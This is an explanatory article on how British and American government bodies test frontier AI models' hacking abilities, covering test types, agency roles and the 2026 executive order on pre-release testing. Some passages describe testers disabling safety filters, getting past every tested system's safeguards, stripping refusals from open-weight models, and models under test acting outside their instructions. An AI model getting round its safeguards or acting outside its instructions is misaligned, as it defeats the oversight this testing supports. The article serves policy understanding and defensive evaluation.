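# How Governments Test the Hacking Abilities of Frontier AI Models

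## What governments test and how the testing began

Government cyber testing measures how well an AI model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. The United Kingdom has done this testing since 2023 through a body now named the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, leads the unclassified evaluations. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a classified process. Developers often give testers access to a model before releasing it, so that officials have time to act on what they learn.

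The tests concern frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time, so the models that qualify change quickly. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set the threshold above the models then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, neither of which would be called a frontier model now.

NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that can cause harm if someone takes advantage of it or sets it off by accident. An exploit is the method, usually a piece of code, for taking advantage of it. A worn lock is a vulnerability, and a key filed to fit that lock is an exploit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that an attacker needs both, and that skill at finding flaws does not guarantee skill at using them. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so they have had no chance to fix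 it.

Most current tests also involve agents, which are models set up to act by themselves over many steps using software tools. The program that connects a model to its tools is called a scaffold. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, a better scaffold consistently raised scores on the institute's cyber tests with no change to the model, so a test result measures the model and its tools together.

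### Capability, safeguards and harm

Government cyber testing mainly measures whether a model can carry out an attack. Public discussion of AI and hacking tends to conflate this with whether the model's safeguards will stop a user who asks for an attack, and how much damage would follow if those safeguards failed.

Safeguards interfere with measuring capability. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run cyber classifiers, separate filters that block such requests. A model that refuses to attack a practice server and a model that lacks the skill would both score zero. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its staff therefore test under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. This approximates what an attacker would have after getting past the safeguards, which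 is a realistic case to plan for. By the end of 2025 the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and not run the filters.

Testers use separate methods to measure how well a model's safeguards hold. They pose as attackers, try to extract forbidden answers, and record how much expert effort it takes. When the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart, the effort rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. That comparison concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute found that safeguards against other kinds of request were much easier to get past. It also found that more capable models were hardly better at resisting attack. Differences in capability, measured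 on a science exam, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A government therefore learns very little about a model's safeguards by testing its hacking ability, and vice versa.

A high score on a hacking test is evidence of a model's skill, but it doesn't predict harm, which also depends on things that no test of a model contains, such as who has access to it and how well the targets defend themselves. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tested a model from the US developer Anthropic on simulated networks with no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against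 well-defended ones. Defenders can also use the same skill to find and repair flaws in their own software, and the White House noted in 2023 that cyber capabilities might be worth including in a product for that reason.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Most of the published results come from two basic kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security exercise that the model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called the flag. For example, testers might build a website for an imaginary library and store a file on it that visitors shouldn't be able to open. The file contains a nonsense phrase, such as "blue-teapot-42". The model gets the site's address and some tools, and it passes if it returns the phrase. Testers only have to check whether the phrase matches, and it is almost impossible to guess.

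UK AISI grades these tasks by the experience a human would need to solve them. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years. The tests are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models. But each task tests a specific skill in isolation, while a real intrusion combines many skills over hours or weeks.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a multi-step attack. A range might imitate the network of a furniture company, with a dozen machines that include front-desk laptops, a mail server and an archive of design drawings. Testers put a fake drawing of a chair in the archive and start the model on a front-desk laptop with the goal of reaching it. No direct route leads from the laptop to the drawing, so the model has to move from machine to machine, keep track of what it has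 learned and recover from dead ends. Testers can count how many steps it completes, which is more informative than a pass or fail. The best-known British range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete all of them.

### The first institutes

The British effort started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The United States began with voluntary commitments from seven companies, which the White House announced on 21 July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised internal and external red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its faults, and agreed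 to share information with governments. The White House asked them to pay significant attention to the ways a model could help with "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", but its text did not name a government body to run its own tests.

That came in the first week of November 2023, around an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. On 1 November, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The institute would be part of NIST and support the duties that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed the same week, gave to the Commerce Department. In its press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) emphasized evaluating the most advanced models. On 2 November, the UK government launched its own AI Safety Institute, which made the taskforce permanent.

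*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the UK government's reasons for creating the institute. Most evaluations of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard of quality and no way for outsiders to verify the results. Ministers also argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

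In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), wrote that nine leading AI companies had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. By February 2024 the institute had begun pre-deployment testing. Hogarth named cyber offence as one of two priority workstreams on misuse, alongside chemical and biological capabilities, and listed safeguard testing as a separate line of work.

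In the first cyber tests, staff probed models through chat. Capture-the-flag tasks came next, then cyber ranges, as each generation of models became too capable for the tests made for the last. In late 2023 the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task until 2025. Capability results from before 2025 show where the measurements started, but they are badly misleading as evidence about current models.

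### New names in 2025

Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names within four months of each other. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists cyber-attacks among the risks that the new name was meant to reflect, along with chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. The remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

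It is less clear how much the work itself changed. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. That seems fair for cyber testing, which had been a priority since at least early 2024. But the founding paper had also included plans to evaluate biased outputs and discrimination, and ministers moved that work to other programmes. The institute's trends report at the end of 2025 still went beyond security, covering political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

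The American change was more political. President Trump had rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. On 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI, complaining in a statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI's listed duties suggest more continuity than that rhetoric does. The department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity first among the examples. It also told the centre to assess AI systems from rival countries, including by searching for hidden backdoors. TRAINS, an interagency testing taskforce set up in 2024, survived the change and later grew, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

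### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. By June it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations.

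Anthropic said it would not release the model more widely until it had filters that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the company was worried because the model could turn vulnerabilities into working exploits and then join those exploits into complete attacks. By October Anthropic was offering later Mythos models to vetted security professionals with fewer blocking filters than ordinary customers face, so the same model can be in use with different safeguards.

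Finance officials reacted within days. *That Mythos Moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes urgent talks in Britain among the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell reportedly summoned the heads of major banks. Others thought Anthropic was selling fear. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things.

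Officials could not easily settle that argument using what Anthropic had published. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have been irresponsible. They conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they posted cryptographic hashes, which would later let them prove that they had already held a given document. But hashes don't show how serious a flaw is, and the documents might not appear until 135 days after Anthropic had reported the flaw to the software's maker, which was too long for a central bank to wait. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how people read the evidence it held, which was the problem that British ministers had described in 2023.

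Carlini and colleagues gave governments a further reason to test. They reported that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos to hack, and that the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every developer is pursuing. If that is right, any new frontier model may need a cyber test, whether or not its developer built it for cyber work. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* was describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos.

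Britain already had a testing institute with early access to Mythos Preview and earlier results to compare with the new ones. Stephenson Harwood says the institute has run the same tests since 2023, which slightly overstates its record. Its published comparison goes back to models from November 2022 on the easier tasks, but only to August 2025 on the harder ones. That was enough to show that Mythos Preview was a real improvement on its predecessors, which had themselves been improving quickly. In Washington, where the administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety measures, some officials now wanted the government to have first access to new models, though without the power to block a release. An executive order followed in June, and by August the White House had completed the testing framework it called for, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests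 for AI models’ hacking powers*.

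## How governments order the tests

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. Agencies must follow it, but it can force a private company to act only if it draws on a power that Congress has given the president. President Biden's 2023 AI order drew on such a power, but President Trump's June 2026 order doesn't, so developers can decline the testing it set up. In Britain, ministers created a permanent institute that can arrange a test whenever a developer agrees, without waiting for an order.

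### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest provisions rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make demands of private industry for national defence. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from every company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large general-purpose models whose abilities could pose a serious risk to security, even if their developers had added safeguards. One of the order's three examples was a model that could enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.

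A definition based on abilities is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. The order therefore included an interim rule based on the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate before it starts. Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, or 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological data.

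The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of red-team tests. NIST had 270 days to write guidance for those tests. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on a list of dangers, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

Biden's order let the government demand a company's test results but gave it no right to test the model itself. In *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), Axios first reported that the government would have run independent tests under the order, then corrected the story. The order asked for reports "on an ongoing basis" and did not tie them to a release date, although Shepardson, Alper and Shah (2026), in *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports*, wrote that developers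 had to share their results before release.

Biden also told NIST to produce benchmarks for measuring dangerous capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity, and told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating threats to areas such as nuclear security and critical infrastructure. Under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, he told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

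Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to end all the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced models, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). That left the United States with testing by agreement, which had never depended on the reporting rules.

### The drafting of Executive Order 14409

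Claude Mythos Preview made officials reconsider in the spring of 2026, and some wanted to go further than Biden had. Shepardson and colleagues reported on 4 May that the White House was discussing a formal government review of new models and a working group of officials and technology executives to design it. Axios described a separate plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of the models used by federal, state and local governments. An Axios source said work on this plan had begun before Mythos.

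Other officials wanted to make pre-release review a condition of government contracts, according to *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026). This would have pressured only developers that wanted federal business, without requiring them by law to submit anything.

The most demanding idea came from Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted him on 6 May as saying that developers might release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so this would have been a licensing system. The White House backed away almost at once. Susie Wiles, chief of staff, posted that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers", which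 Mitchell took as a sign that drug-style approval was unlikely.

Over the following two weeks, the drafters removed the mandatory terms from the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that an earlier draft would have required developers to give officials early access, while the version then in circulation made it voluntary. Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, gave a similar account.

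On Tuesday 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, briefed AI companies on the plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI attended, according to a report by The Information cited in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (Srivastava, 2026). By then, much of the bargaining was over how long the government would have with a model. One version gave it up to 90 days, and some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days, according to *White House Postpones Executive Order On A.I.* (Gold and Holmes).

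The White House then invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May. It canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

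The reporting on what changed Trump's mind relies heavily on anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he spoke between Wednesday night and Thursday morning with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI czar. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that a voluntary review would become a licensing regime. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays another explanation from Politico, that the top chief executives could not make it to the ceremony. One industry source cited by Axios also asked what expertise the Treasury had in finding software flaws, and whether 90 days of American access would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

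Politico and Axios (2026) published the unsigned draft the next day. The draft already contained the clause disclaiming mandatory licensing, in the same words as the final order, so the clause was not a concession won by the delay. The clause also could not have answered Sacks's objection, which was about what later officials might build on a voluntary system. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, accepted that a voluntary programme can become a template for a mandatory one. They thought the risk was worth taking because, without the order, access would continue through back channels on terms that officials set case by case.

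Trump signed the order on 2 June, this time in private. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) called the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, and a comparison of the two supports this. Most of the changes are trivial, such as "U.S. Government" becoming "Federal Government", but the lobbying firm BGR (2026) identified two that matter.

The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order, which is still about twice what some companies had asked for. The draft required the agencies in charge to consult the director of NIST, while the signed order requires them to consult the Secretary of Commerce "through" the director. This gave the secretary a formal role but added no new agency, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice-President Vance, called the shorter period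 "a minor win for the tech industry". In his view, Sacks had won the dispute over the delay but lost the larger one, because Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains all the testing provisions. It is less than a page and a half long and directs agencies to act. Three officials must carry it out: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA.

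The order, dated 2 June, gave them 60 days to design the system, so the deadline was Saturday 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met it. The 60 days run from the date of the order, not from 5 June, when the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets no deadline for testing models.

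**The benchmark and the threshold.** Under clause (a), the agencies must build and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber work, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't give a number, list the tasks or describe what a model above the threshold can do. Under Biden's interim rule, a developer could work out for itself whether it had to report, but because this benchmark is classified, it now has to ask whether its model is covered.

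The clause then provides that the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials. Read strictly, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, which is what the previous sentence requires the agencies to determine. Most readers think it also covers deciding whether each model meets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), for example, objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The drafters probably intended this broader reading, because otherwise the order would name nobody to judge individual models.

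It is also slightly unclear who runs the tests. The White House fact sheet released with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies would test their own models. The order suggests that the agencies would do the testing, since it has them share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". That wording lets the agencies withhold results.

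Clause (b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They could also work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

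All of these steps are voluntary for the developer. The order doesn't require a company to ask about its model, announce that one is coming or hand it over. The leaked draft didn't require advance notice of major releases either, although one report on the briefing in May had said that developers would have to give it to the government.

Access under the framework is subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, including protection against insiders who might leak or steal the model. The order leaves the details to the framework. Developers have good reason to want those details in a signed agreement. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company whose secrets leaked from a testing facility could not sue based on the order alone.

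The 30-day period in the order ends when a model is released to trusted partners, and the order sets no interval before public release. Many accounts get this wrong. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes access "up to 30 days before public release", and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a 30-day review before public release.

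Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. Government testers could have it from 1 September. The public might get it on 2 October, the following spring, or never. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that "never" is a real possibility. The government may therefore have much longer than 30 days before the public can use a model, but the order guarantees no minimum, because "up to 30 days" is a maximum. The period is also counted back from the release to trusted partners, so if a developer went straight to public release, there would be no date to count from.

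**The bar on licensing.** Clause (c) bars officials from reading "this section" as authority to create a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or permits. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president could still sign another order that relied on a different power. The clause reads like a broader prohibition, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) says the text "explicitly forbids" an approval regime like the FDA's. The fact sheet also makes the assurance sound broader than it is, because it drops the reference to the section.

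The order also leaves open what happens if reviewers think a model is dangerous. Mitchell's sources predicted in May that the text would put off that question. The signed version gives officials no power to delay a release and doesn't require developers to fix anything.

Developers may still have reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden find no penalty for staying out. But they warn that a company that does may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner itself.

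The label "covered frontier model" can mark a model as useful to defenders as well as a concern for officials. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", and it mentions rural hospitals and community banks.

### The national security memorandum

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. A presidential memorandum binds agencies much as an executive order does. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's memorandum on the same subject, and is mainly meant to give the government faster access to the best commercial models.

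Its testing provisions mostly serve that purpose. The order deals with what a model could do to other people's computers, while the memorandum deals with whether a system that soldiers and analysts rely on will work, stay under control and resist tampering. A model could therefore pass one kind of test and still raise serious concerns in the other.

Three provisions of the memorandum add to the government's means of testing. By 3 September, officials had to plan computing resources that should include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. By 3 October, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI systems. White House officials review the methods, which are then published "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. Also by 3 October, defence, energy and intelligence officials had to form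 partnerships with "willing" companies to help protect their models from theft. The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. The memorandum does not mention covered frontier models or make the new benchmark a condition of selling to the government.

The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no supplier may be able to switch off a system the military depends on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum lists "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible grounds. This gives agencies a way to keep testing the models of a company they have stopped buying from. That could matter in disputes like the one earlier in 2026 over how the military could use Anthropic's models, in which the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

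### The British route

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up by announcement in 2023, without an act of Parliament giving it powers over developers. It appears to rely legally on ministers' ordinary freedom to organise their own departments and spend the money Parliament votes for them. It can therefore hire staff, build cyber ranges and sign agreements, but it cannot make a company hand over a model. Its testing was still voluntary in June 2026, according to Levi and colleagues, who nonetheless see it as a more institutionalized government role than the American framework provides. The European Union goes further than either country by placing binding duties on providers of general-purpose models through its AI Act, with significant penalties for breaking them.

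The main advantage of a standing institute is speed. When a developer offers a new model, the institute's staff can start work under their existing remit, whereas US officials spent May arguing over a text and then another 60 days designing a framework. Britain's advantage is a little smaller than this suggests, because the United States also has a standing body, CAISI, which tests models by agreement and needs no order for each one. The Trump administration lacked a classified process centred on the NSA and a way to bring developers into it.

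An arrangement of this kind is also easy to change. Peter Kyle narrowed the British institute's remit with an announcement in 2025, and Howard Lutnick remade the American institute in much the same way a few months later. British testers also depend on American companies being free to share their models. Four months after Trump signed his order, it was still unresolved whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from giving a model to foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

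## Which agencies set the standard, run the tests and decide

Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of building the American benchmark. The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered. The order doesn't mention CAISI, the civilian centre that leads the government's unclassified testing. CAISI is involved only through its parent agency, NIST, which the three agencies must consult.

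### The agencies named in the order

The first three rows below come from the White House order, and the last comes from CAISI's own list of duties.

| Task | Who does it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) |
| Decide which models count as covered | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, director of CISA, others in the defence department |
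| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| Lead unclassified evaluations | CAISI | Defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |

Commerce, NIST and the Treasury have a role in designing the benchmark, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult them about any particular model. CISA helps build the benchmark and is also one of several advisers on the result, though the director can disagree with all of them.

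The order doesn't name a lead agency for the benchmark, and readers have disagreed about which agency leads. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists the NSA first for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Treasury as developing the benchmark with the other two. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work, and with what resources.

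By late August the NSA had taken a key role in the testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. Access to "all" models would exceed what the order offers, because its 30-day period applies only to covered models. But the NSA needs to see some models that turn out not to be covered, because somebody has to examine a model to learn that it falls below the threshold.

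The NSA mainly contributes knowledge of real attacks, which it gains by spying on foreign communications and helping to protect the government's most sensitive networks. It already had a centre for AI security, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center after the president's preferred term for AI. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September the agency was planning a larger overhaul, with five mission centres, including new ones for AI, China and cyber.

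CISA should contribute knowledge of the defenders. It works with the civilian agencies, utilities and hospitals that attackers target, and some of those organisations are obvious candidates for trusted partners. But CISA has lost a third of its workforce and almost every senior career official under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. CISA had also gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. In November he nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, Nextgov reported.

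The Treasury is the surprising choice because it isn't known for testing software, though it has close ties to the banks, which have a lot to lose from a wave of AI hacking. Its role makes more sense given that the order also told it to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. A government test of a strong model could easily turn up new flaws, and the clearinghouse would be a natural place to send them. In July the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

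Two White House officials have a say at both stages: Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Cairncross also represents the White House chief of staff while the agencies design the system. The two mostly provide coordination and access to the president, which can matter more than technical skill when agencies disagree. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) is addressed to Cairncross and Kratsios, although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. It asks about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

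### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI staff already test frontier models under agreements with the companies that build them. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expected this expertise to give the centre a meaningful role in the new reviews, despite the order's omissions.

CAISI also chairs TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. When its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up the taskforce in November 2024, the other members were:

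- the Defense Department, including the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies. The agencies share experts and equipment, develop new tests together and run joint red-team exercises. Their work covers several subjects, including cybersecurity and nuclear, chemical and biological risks. This lets a small civilian centre draw on specialists it could not hire itself.

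In May 2026, a civilian agency chaired a group that included the NSA. A month later, the order gave the decision to the NSA's director and left the civilian side to advise. The order does not mention or abolish TRAINS. The three lead agencies could still use the taskforce, because the order directs them to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

CAISI's position weakened over the following months. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in office, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, called the centre "tiny".

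*AP sources* (2026), the PBS News version of the same story, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is still formally part of Commerce. Informal reporting is a worry because it leaves little record of who asked for what. If testers found that a politically favoured company's model was dangerous, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had pressured the testers to soften the result.

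The centre is still working, under yet another name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties much like those of 2025 and an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released two weeks after Trump signed the order. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance about uplift, which usually means the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

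The agencies still work together. On 20 October the NSA (2026), CAISI, CISA and others issued joint guidance on what to do when a model under test acts outside its instructions.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence. The vice-president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government is responsible for. That mandate is broad enough for it to propose reassigning the roles given out in the June order.

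Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. This is odd, because the force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure, which is a large part of CISA's normal work. The force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

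As Geller's title suggests, expertise is also a concern. None of the task force's four leaders runs the NSA, CISA or CAISI, and people who have never tested a model's hacking abilities may find it hard to judge how far to trust a result. The leaders can borrow staff from all three agencies, though, and a task force that sets policy doesn't need to run tests itself.

The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120 days from that meeting, which would make the report due on 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission the president's science advisers to do a separate study of AI risk, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as one of its three subjects. They did not discuss new laws or rules.

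The work announced by mid-October mostly concerned incidents and promises, with little about benchmarks. Michael is building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Clayton and Cairncross are running a working group on an accord that AI chief executives signed at the White House in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". The leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but their body had not yet proposed any rules.

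### Britain and joint tests

In Britain, the civilian UK AISI runs the tests and publishes many of the results. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ (the British counterpart of the NSA), advises companies and public bodies on how to defend themselves.

The two bodies work together. When ministers renamed the institute in 2025, they wanted it to build on the centre's expertise. In the response to Claude Mythos Preview, the institute tested the model while the centre joined talks with financial regulators.

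The British example suggests that a civilian tester can use an intelligence agency's knowledge without coming under its control. It's weaker evidence about who should make decisions, because UK AISI doesn't designate models as covered or make similar decisions, and nobody in Britain has a role quite like the NSA director's.

Governments have also tested models together. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both tests included cyber tasks. The institutes ran their tests separately and shared their findings, so each could partly check the other's work.

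In November 2024 the United States also hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, in San Francisco. In July 2025 members published a joint exercise on testing agents, part of which covered cybersecurity. They mainly wanted to improve their methods, because two institutes can give the same model different scores if they set up a test differently.

Executive Order 14409 does not provide for joint testing with other governments. CAISI still represents the United States abroad, but its listed role there is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and to secure American dominance of international standards. It could run joint tests within that role, but they are clearly not the priority.

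### Civilian or intelligence control

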